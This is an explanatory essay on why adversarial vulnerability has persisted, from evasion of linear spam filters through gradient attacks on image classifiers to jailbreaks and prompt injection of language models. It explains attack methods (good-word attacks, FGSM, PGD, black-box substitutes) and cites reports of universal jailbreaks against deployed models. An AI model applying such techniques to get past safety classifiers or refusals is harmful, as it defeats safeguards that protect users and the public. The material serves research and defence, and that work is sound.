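# Why adversarial vulnerability has persisted from linear classifiers to language-model jailbreaks

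## What is an adversarial input, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial machine learning studies how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and how to stop them. It centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make a model get them wrong, even though the model handles similar ordinary inputs correctly. One example is a spam email that gets past a filter after the sender swaps a few words. Another is a photograph of a cat that a program labels "guacamole" because someone has changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice.

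Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the subject to 2004, when researchers attacked linear spam filters, which are among the simplest learning systems. They call it a misconception that the subject began in 2014, the date many papers give, when failures of this kind in deep neural networks for image recognition began to draw wide attention. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the problem from spam filters through image classifiers to the large language models behind today's chatbots, and they consider even the simplest version of the image problem largely unsolved.

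Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported for the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that every frontier model could still be jailbroken, meaning that an attacker could get it to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Within six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models had grown from ten minutes to seven hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on those two models, where the company says it changed when they refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

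The models have changed several times since 2004, but inputs found by deliberate search still make them fail. It is harder to say whether this is one persistent weakness or several that look alike. The answer depends on what people have measured.

### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier takes an input, computes a numerical score for each label in a fixed set, and returns the label with the highest score. Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the top two scores tie, and an image that crosses it gets a different label.

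For example, suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The classifier doubles the first value, subtracts three times the second, adds the third, and adds 90. It labels the image "cat" if the result is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Here the result is 200 − 450 + 200 + 90 = 40, so the classifier labels the image "cat".

The numbers 2, −3, 1 and 90 are the model's parameters, which are set by a training program. The program starts from arbitrary values and measures the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low score. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether the loss rises or falls, and how steeply, when each parameter is increased slightly. It adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled examples. This procedure is called gradient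 descent. A large network learns the same way, but it has billions of parameters and a much more complex boundary.

An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. In the toy case the score's gradient is (2, −3, 1), so darkening the first pixel, brightening the second and darkening the third all lower the score. Moving each by 8 gives 92, 158 and 192. The score falls to −8, and the classifier now labels the cat a dog.

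Of the eight ways to move all three pixels by exactly 8, up or down, only one changes the answer from "cat". Random noise of that size would cause a failure one time in eight, while an attacker who follows the gradient finds the harmful combination at once. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers instead of three. Harmful combinations can then be so rare that random noise will practically never hit one, but the gradient still leads to them.

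### Average case and worst case

The accuracy figures that developers usually advertise are averages over ordinary data. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write the quantity that normal training tries to make small as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the source of ordinary data, $m_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. Adversarial risk puts an opponent inside the average:

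$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

For each ordinary input $x$, we now take the worst loss in its neighbourhood $N_\epsilon(x)$, the set of inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. This worst-case loss can differ from the ordinary loss by nearly the largest amount possible.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits. It got 99.2% of the test images right. When they altered each image with a single step along the gradient, moving each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4%, below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing.

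Both figures are correct. The 99.2% applies to images from the same source as the training images. That source almost never produces the altered images, so they barely affect the average. Collecting more ordinary test data would not help much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs it on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker needs only one failure and can search for it instead of sampling at random.

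### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, the claim tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

An attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. Someone who writes a computer virus, for example, wants a detector to label it "harmless" and gains nothing when the detector labels a harmless file as a virus.

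Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. However, an adversarial example made for one model often succeeds on another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. This is called transfer, and it lets a black-box attacker build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and send the resulting example to the real target.

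An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces. Carlini and colleagues give little weight to any other kind of test. They follow an old principle of cryptography, which holds that designers should assume the opponent knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key.

For images, the limit on what an attacker may change is usually set as a distance from the original image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the standard distance measures, of which two matter most. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

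The attack on the three-pixel cat changed the pixels by −8, +8 and −8, which gives it an L-infinity size of 8 and an L2 size of √192, or about 13.9. It would be allowed under an L-infinity limit of 8 but not under an L2 limit of 12. To meet the L2 limit, the attacker can change the second pixel more, since it affects the score most, and the other two less. Changes of −6.4, +9.6 and −3.2 have an L2 size of about 12 and bring the score to roughly −5, so the model again classifies the cat as a dog. This second attack would break the L-infinity limit, because one pixel changes by more than 8. An L-infinity limit lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly, while an L2 limit allows a few larger changes, so a model that withstands attacks under one limit may fail under the other.

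Neither distance matches human perception very well, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within a limit on either. Carlini and colleagues defend the limits as a minimum standard. A model that fails on tiny changes will almost certainly fail in real use too, though withstanding them doesn't guarantee success there.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit on changes to the input. Ideally, testers would use the worst input within that limit, but nobody can search all the allowed inputs for a large network, so testers use the worst input that an attack has found.

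Mądry and colleagues also trained a hardened version of their digit reader, by adversarial training: they generated attacks against the network during training and trained it on those. They then attacked the finished network, with full access, using searches of increasing effort. (A search of many steps recomputes the gradient after each one; a restart begins again from a new random point near the image.)

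| Search | Accuracy of the hardened network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% |
| One step | 95.6% |
| 40 steps | 93.2% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, and only the search improved. A tester who had stopped at 40 steps would have reported 93.2%, which is too high. The 89.3% may also be too high, because every robustness measurement of this kind is only an upper bound on the true figure. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the output, which Carlini and Wagner note is much harder to get.

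Four points is a small correction compared with one that Uesato and colleagues found. They tested a defense that cleans up images before classifying them, using ImageNet, a large standard photograph collection. Under the original style of test, the defense kept 75% accuracy against changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. Under a stronger search within the same limit, it kept 0%. They call the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and its measured risk "obscurity". A defense with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack used to test it fails to find.

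*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check of whether an attack is strong enough to test a defense. Evaluators modify the defended model so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then run the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure against the original defense isn't evidence of robustness. Passing the check still doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough. Even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that a model is robust on an input, though one successful attack proves that it isn't.

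### From wrong labels to forbidden answers

A language model works as a classifier run repeatedly. At each step it scores every possible next fragment of text, picks one, and adds it to the text so far. Developers first train it by gradient descent to predict the next fragment in a very large body of writing. They then train it on example conversations, including polite refusals of dangerous requests, and on ratings of its answers, so that the answers people (or other models) prefer become more probable. This further training teaches the model to refuse some requests, among other behaviors. The same parameters encode refusal and everything else the model has learned, and they may well still contain the knowledge needed to answer a forbidden question.

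A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is normally the user. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, though testers differ on how wide the range must be. Prompt injection is a different problem, in which the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these instructions redirect the model against the user's wishes.

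Safeguards are measures against misuse of a deployed model. Besides refusal training, developers use monitoring, limits on who gets access, and safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful.

For language models, testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or targeted requests in which an attack achieves its goal. These two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working and the attacker can make a hundred attempts per request, the success rate is 1% by attempts and about 63% by requests.

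Failed attacks pose the same problem here, but the bound is reversed, so a measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. FAR.AI, a research organization that tests safeguards, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that two of the four leading models it examined, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, held against every attack it ran, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. Yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The two reports are compatible because FAR.AI's finding applies only to the attacks it ran and to that price.

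### Three meanings of "persist"

The weakest claim is that each generation of models does well on ordinary inputs and much worse on inputs an opponent selects. To test it, we only need to measure each generation's performance on both kinds of input. This gap can persist even as attacks become slower and more expensive, as they did for some of the models Davies described. Rando and colleagues similarly accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but hold that worst-case security has barely improved.

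A stronger claim is that roughly the same search method defeats both old and new models. The evidence for this already looks mixed. Following the gradient suits images because pixels can change by tiny amounts, while text can only change by whole words or pieces of words. Rando and colleagues find that human experts often produce the best attacks on language models, whereas automated search used to beat people easily on images.

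The strongest claim is that the cause persists, meaning that some property of how these systems learn produces the failure in all of them. Only this claim would justify predictions about architectures nobody has built yet, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A spam filter might fail because it adds up the evidence of single words, and a chatbot because its refusal training covered too few ways of asking. Both would show a similar gap between average and worst-case performance, but a fix for one wouldn't help the other.

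A series of broken defenses doesn't establish a common cause either, since careless testing alone could produce it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that language-model research may be repeating a cycle from image research, in which flawed defenses appear and better evaluations later expose the flaws. Some of what has persisted since 2004 may therefore be poor testing by researchers.

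## How were linear spam filters evaded?

The spam filters that researchers attacked in 2004 combined evidence from single words. The most popular kind, the naive Bayes filter, starts from counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose "pills" is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, "cheap" is 5 times as common, and "order" is twice as common. If half of all mail is spam, a message with these three words has odds of 20 × 5 × 2, or 200 to 1, of being spam. A filter that blocks everything above 20 to 1 will block it. (The "naive" part is that the filter multiplies the ratios as though the words occurred independently of one another.)

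Now the spammer adds "meeting", "Thursday" and "draft" to the bottom of the message, leaving the pill advertisement unchanged. These words are 3, 2.5 and 2 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so the filter's odds that the message is spam fall by a factor of 15, to about 13 to 1, and the message gets through.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The filter blocks a message when

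$$\sum_i w_i x_i > T,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the word's weight, and $T$ is the threshold. In the example the spam words weigh 3.0, 1.6 and 0.7, which makes 5.3 against a threshold of 3.0. The innocent words weigh −1.1, −0.9 and −0.7 and bring the total down to 2.6.

In a linear spam filter, each word contributes a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other words. "Meeting" counts as much toward legitimacy in an advertisement for pills as in a note from a colleague. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, identified this as the weakness attackers could exploit.

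### Could spammers find the right words?

In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) thought spammers could get past a filter of this kind only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. He reported that they were trying both without success, and that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Graham expected added words to fail because the most innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends and the jargon of their job, differ for every recipient. He thought spammers had no way of finding them out (quoted in Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*).

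Graham-Cumming had tested this in 2004 on POPFile, an email filter he worked on. He first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then gave the attacker feedback by including a remote image in each message. The image loaded when someone opened the message, so the sender could see that the message had arrived. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second filter on the words he had added to it. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

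Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and switching off remote images defeats it. He also tried a simpler method, looking at uncommon words that appeared online near his own email address. He reported that his filter treated around 40% of them as purely legitimate. This worked less well than sending the 10,000 messages, but it needed no feedback. The result comes from only one mailbox, but it shows that an attacker can sometimes find online the words that a recipient's filter associates with legitimate mail.

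In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter, making the attack white-box. They treated filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points when a message gets through and loses one point per added word, so it can be worth adding up to 20 words. The best strategy is to add the words with the most negative weights first and stop once the message passes.

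The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it estimates the probability that a spammer started with some other message and altered it into this one. A message with just enough innocent words to score below the old threshold therefore becomes suspicious. Against the word-adding attack, this filter missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed with no attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. Against the synonym attack, it missed 164.

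In the test that suggested a nearly complete fix, the spammer was still attacking the old filter. The new filter had been designed to counter exactly that behavior, so the test did not involve an adaptive attack. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter take turns adapting, the contest over added words never settled. Spammers used the good words so much that they no longer indicated legitimate mail, then abandoned them, and the words became good indicators again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, both well above that of a filter that ignored the spammer.

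### What an attacker can learn by asking

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied what an attacker could achieve by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. Their attacker starts with one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it lets through, and tries to get the spam past the filter with as few word changes as possible.

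Working out the filter exactly can be very hard. When each word is either present or absent, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the attacker doesn't need to know the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

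Their algorithm treats the legitimate message as a heavily changed version of the spam. It undoes every unnecessary change, then looks for pairs of changes that it can replace with a single new one, and stops when neither step works. The result has at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to evade the filter. If fewer than half as many were enough, the most useful of those would lower the spam score more than the two least useful current changes combined, so the algorithm could have made that swap and would not have stopped.

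Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter has the same weights-and-threshold form as naive Bayes, but its weights are set specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack on naive Bayes needed 23 word changes and about 261,000 queries, while the median attack on maximum entropy needed 10 changes and about 119,000 queries. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the queries to about 25,000 for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy, but required a few more changes. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a useful starting point (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy).

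A spammer would rather reuse one list of words on every message than make hundreds of thousands of queries for a single message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how long such a list has to be. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. Words that are common in ordinary English worked better, but it usually took over a thousand of them to get a message through. The best list that required no queries consisted of words common in public sources, such as news articles or online discussions, but rare in spam. With queries, the attacker could build a message that the filter only just blocks, then test which single words get it through when added.

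The table shows how many words it took to get half of the previously blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public text with spam | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| Taking the first good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Searching for the best words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

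Whether 60,000 queries is too many depends on the target. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 queries is reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of wrongly blocked messages, but it was much easier to beat with queries. Its training had put large weights on particular words, and adding the word most indicative of legitimate mail moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to getting through. The corresponding word in the naive Bayes filter moved it only 13% of the way. So by 2005 there was already a case where the filter with better average accuracy was less resistant to attack, and the models were simple enough to see why.

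Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Their best word lists cut the amount of blocked spam by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and 99.9% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters on the same word lists and did not search for new ones. They "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than the spammer's next search.

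In 2006, Graham-Cumming concluded from this research that such attacks were real, but either impractical or possible to defeat. That seems fair for the attacks he reviewed. Biggio and Roli describe how, from 2005, spammers also avoided filters that analyzed an email's words by putting their text inside attached images. Filter developers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the images with random patterns to make the text harder for it to read.

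### Many small changes

Good-word attacks rely on a few features with large weights. A linear model can also fail when no single feature matters much, if the attacker can change every feature slightly. This hardly applies to email, where a word is either present or absent, but it does apply to images.

Suppose the attacker may change each input $x_i$ by an amount $\delta_i$ no larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The score then changes by

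$$\sum_i w_i(x_i+\delta_i)-\sum_i w_i x_i=\sum_i w_i\delta_i.$$

The most that input $i$ can take off the score is $\varepsilon|w_i|$. As with the three-pixel cat, the attacker achieves this by moving the input against the sign of its weight. Doing so for every input at once lowers the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose these values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Moving one value from its minimum to its maximum changes the score by only 0.01. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale and far too small to see. Shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, as much as moving 590 values from one end of the scale to the other.

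If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical size of a sum of $n$ equal-sized terms with random signs grows with $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$, so here it is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. The effect of the aligned changes is about 388 times larger, which is the square root of the number of inputs. Random noise would have to move each value by about 1.5 to have a typical effect of 5.9, which is more than the range from 0 to 1 allows.

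A drop of 5.9 changes the label only if the score was less than 5.9 above the threshold. The drop grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $n$, only if the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the effect of the aligned change still grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the effect of random noise stays constant. If they shrink in proportion to $1/n$, the effect of the aligned change stops growing. Researchers later applied the same rule to deep networks as the fast gradient sign method, but they disagree about whether this arithmetic explains why those networks fail.

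### Spreading the weight

Good-word attacks exploit large weights, so one defense is to avoid large weights. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained classifiers assuming that an opponent would delete up to $K$ features from every example, choosing those that most supported the correct label. In the pills example with $K = 1$, the opponent deletes "pills", which lowers the score from 5.3 to 2.3 and lets the message through. Training then has to put enough weight on other words to catch the message without "pills".

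They compared this method with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. On pairs of handwritten digits, the new method's error rate rose more slowly as pixels were deleted, up to 150 of the 784. On one spam collection, it did better even with nothing deleted. On another, it did better until about 20 of the 185 words were deleted. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

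Globerson and Roweis trained against the worst possible deletions but tested the digit classifiers on random ones, which shows robustness to missing data rather than to an attacker. They also assumed an attacker who only deletes words, while spammers mostly add them. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, applied the same general idea to email by spreading the weights more evenly, so that a spammer has to change more words.

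Limiting the weights forces the spammer to add more words to each message. The pills message is 2.3 above the threshold, so three innocent words with weights around −1 are enough to get it through. If no innocent word has a weight below −0.1, the spammer needs at least 23. Lowd and Meek tested this on their maximum entropy filter by penalizing large weights more heavily during training. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Even doubling the number of words isn't much of an obstacle, because extra words cost almost nothing to send.

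Spreading the weight can also make a classifier more vulnerable to attacks that change many inputs slightly. Suppose two classifiers each have 10,000 inputs. The first puts a weight of 1 on a single input and ignores the rest, while the second puts 0.01 on every input. Both sets of weights have a straight-line length of 1. An attacker who may change one input by 1 can shift the first classifier's score by 1 and the second's by only 0.01. An attacker who may instead change every input by 0.01 can shift the first score by only 0.01 and the second by 1. Consistent with this example, *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that the right penalty on the weights can make a linear classifier much more secure, but that which penalty is right depends on the kind of attack.

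### Would nonlinear models be safer?

This vulnerability might be limited to linear models. In a nonlinear model, the effect of a word can depend on the words around it, so adding "meeting" to a message about pills might not lower its spam score. The decision boundary can also curve around the legitimate examples, leaving fewer directions in which a spammer can change a message to evade the filter.

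*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends Lowd and Meek's result to classifiers with curved boundaries, provided that either the blocked or the permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The attacker can still find a nearly minimal disguise with a polynomial number of queries, without reconstructing the boundary.

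In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues tested whether nonlinear classifiers could also be evaded, using support vector machines with curved boundaries and small neural networks. Unlike a linear model's gradient, a nonlinear model's gradient changes with the input, so their attack recomputed it after each small step, while staying within a set distance of the original input. Following the gradient alone can lead to regions far from any training data, where the score is nearly flat and the search gets stuck, so they added a term that pulls the search toward known examples of the class the attacker wants to imitate.

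"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" demonstrated the method on images of handwritten digits and then on a detector of malicious PDF files, which counted certain keywords in a file's internal structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing parts of a file might disable the malicious code. The attack evaded both linear and nonlinear models. It also worked against the real detector when the attacker designed it using a substitute trained on a small set of similar files.

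Some nonlinear models were harder to evade than others. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* reports that a support vector machine's security depends crucially on its kernel, the function that determines how its boundary can curve. Boundaries that enclosed the legitimate data more tightly were harder to evade. But the models in these experiments were small, and their inputs were mostly word counts, keyword counts or simple images of digits. Deep networks learn their own features from raw pixels, and by 2013 they were much better than older methods at recognizing objects in photographs.

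## Did deep networks and vision transformers remove the weakness?

Most of the deep networks that took over image recognition after 2012 were convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to every value. Since a change too small to see doesn't turn a bus into something else, it was natural to assume that a network good enough to recognize new photographs of buses would also correctly label a very slightly altered copy of an old one.

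Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that assumption by searching for counterexamples. They took an image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for a change $r$ that minimizes

$$c\,\|r\|+\mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l),$$

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the network's score for the wrong label rises. They adjusted the constant $c$ until the change was about as small as it could be while still producing the label $l$.

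The search succeeded on all the images tested, with every network, including AlexNet, whose ImageNet results had done much to start the shift to deep learning. Over 64 photographs, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the usual 255 brightness levels. In the published examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

Szegedy and colleagues compared deep networks with a linear classifier on handwritten digits. Two networks with two hidden layers each misread about 1.6% of ordinary test digits, while the linear classifier misread 7.4%. Making a model misread every training digit took a typical change per pixel of 0.058 and 0.065 for the two networks, and 0.062 for the linear classifier. The deep networks were therefore no harder to fool, despite being more accurate on ordinary digits. Random noise did much less damage. When the noise was about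 16 times as large as these changes, the digits were hardly readable, yet a classifier still got half of them right.

### The same image fools other networks

If these failures came from accidents of training, an image altered to fool one network should have no particular effect on another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting 60,000 training digits in half and training three networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same design as A but learned from the other half. The table shows how often each network misread test digits altered to fool A.

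| Network tested | Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06) | Same change enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| B (other design, same data) | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| C (same design, other data) | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that fools A moves the image barely past A's decision boundary. The boundaries of B and C lie in slightly different places, so both networks still classify most of these images correctly. When the researchers pushed the images further in the same direction, nearly all of them fooled B and almost half fooled C. In this test, changing the training data protected a network more than changing its design did, though neither protected it very well.

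### One step along the gradient

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow, because it solved a separate optimization problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss for the correct label $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which stay fixed. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training on that image. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, raising a pixel by $\varepsilon$ where the sign is positive and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ where the sign is negative.

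Suppose that brightening the first of three pixels raises the loss steeply, brightening the second lowers it slightly, and brightening the third raises it by a barely measurable amount. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.007, the attacker changes them by +0.007, −0.007 and +0.007. The attacker moves the third pixel as far as the first, even though this adds little to the loss, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

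For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst possible change within the limit, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example with 150,528 inputs. For a deep network, it is the worst change only to the extent that the loss is roughly linear near the image. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that it would be, because designers build deep networks from mostly linear pieces to make them easier to train. A change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to alter the label that GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network, gave to a photograph.

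They then measured error rates on whole test sets. The confidence column gives the average probability that the model assigned to its answer.

| Model | Test images | $\varepsilon$ | Error rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax (linear) classifier | Digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (deep) | Digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network (deep) | Small photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

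The maxout network for digits, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, normally misreads about 1% of ordinary digits. Its depth bought some resistance to the one-step attack, since it still got about one altered digit in ten right and the linear classifier got almost none. It was also much more confident in its answers. A change of 0.25 is visible on a digit, though people can read the result without trouble. (The limits for digits and photographs aren't comparable, because the photographs had been rescaled first.)

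Radial basis function networks behaved differently, because they give a high score only to inputs close to a stored pattern. One such network got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. A system that refused to answer below some level of confidence could therefore have caught most of the errors. But these networks generalize badly to ordinary variation, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions that both resisted the attack and fitted their training data well.

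Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but scattered everywhere, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed, because when they moved an image of a digit steadily along the direction that the method gives, it stayed misclassified over a long, unbroken range. An attacker therefore needs only roughly the right direction and enough distance.

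### Many steps within the same limit

As Carlini and Wagner point out, the fast gradient sign method aims at speed and doesn't try to find the best attack. Against a nonlinear network it works better to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each, as Biggio's attack of 2013 did. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, which Mądry and colleagues write as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

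Inside the large brackets is the fast gradient sign step again, with a smaller step size $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ means that after each step the attacker moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. With a limit of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. If the next step would take it to 110, it returns to 108. If the gradient has changed sign by then, the pixel goes back down to 106. (The name says "descent" although the attacker is climbing, because descending on the negative of the loss is the same thing.)

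The extra steps can make an attack far more effective. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) reports attacks on a large convolutional network trained on small photographs, with each pixel allowed to change by at most about 8 brightness levels. The network kept 85.2% accuracy against one step of the fast gradient sign method, but 0% against PGD within the same limit.

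A search of this kind could still miss inputs with much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for such inputs by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone is likely to do much better than PGD. The experiment can't rule out isolated inputs with much higher loss, and it doesn't cover defenses that make the gradient misleading.

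### Attacking a model from outside

All of these attacks need gradients, and a company that keeps its model on its own servers doesn't give them out. A black-box attacker can rely on transfer instead.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured how well altered inputs transfer between similar networks. They trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random choices made during training, and averaged their answers. The averaged answer was wrong on 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole group, and on 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one of the twelve. Altered digits also transferred between very different models. When a deep maxout network and a shallow linear classifier both misread a digit altered to fool the deep one, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

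An attacker who has no similar model can train one. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes how the attacker makes up inputs, sends them to the target, and uses the returned labels to train a substitute.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports a test of this on two commercial services, Amazon's and Google's. The researchers uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to each service, which trained a classifier on them without disclosing its type. They then requested labels for 800 inputs, trained a substitute classifier on those labels, and made adversarial examples for the substitute, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of these images and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

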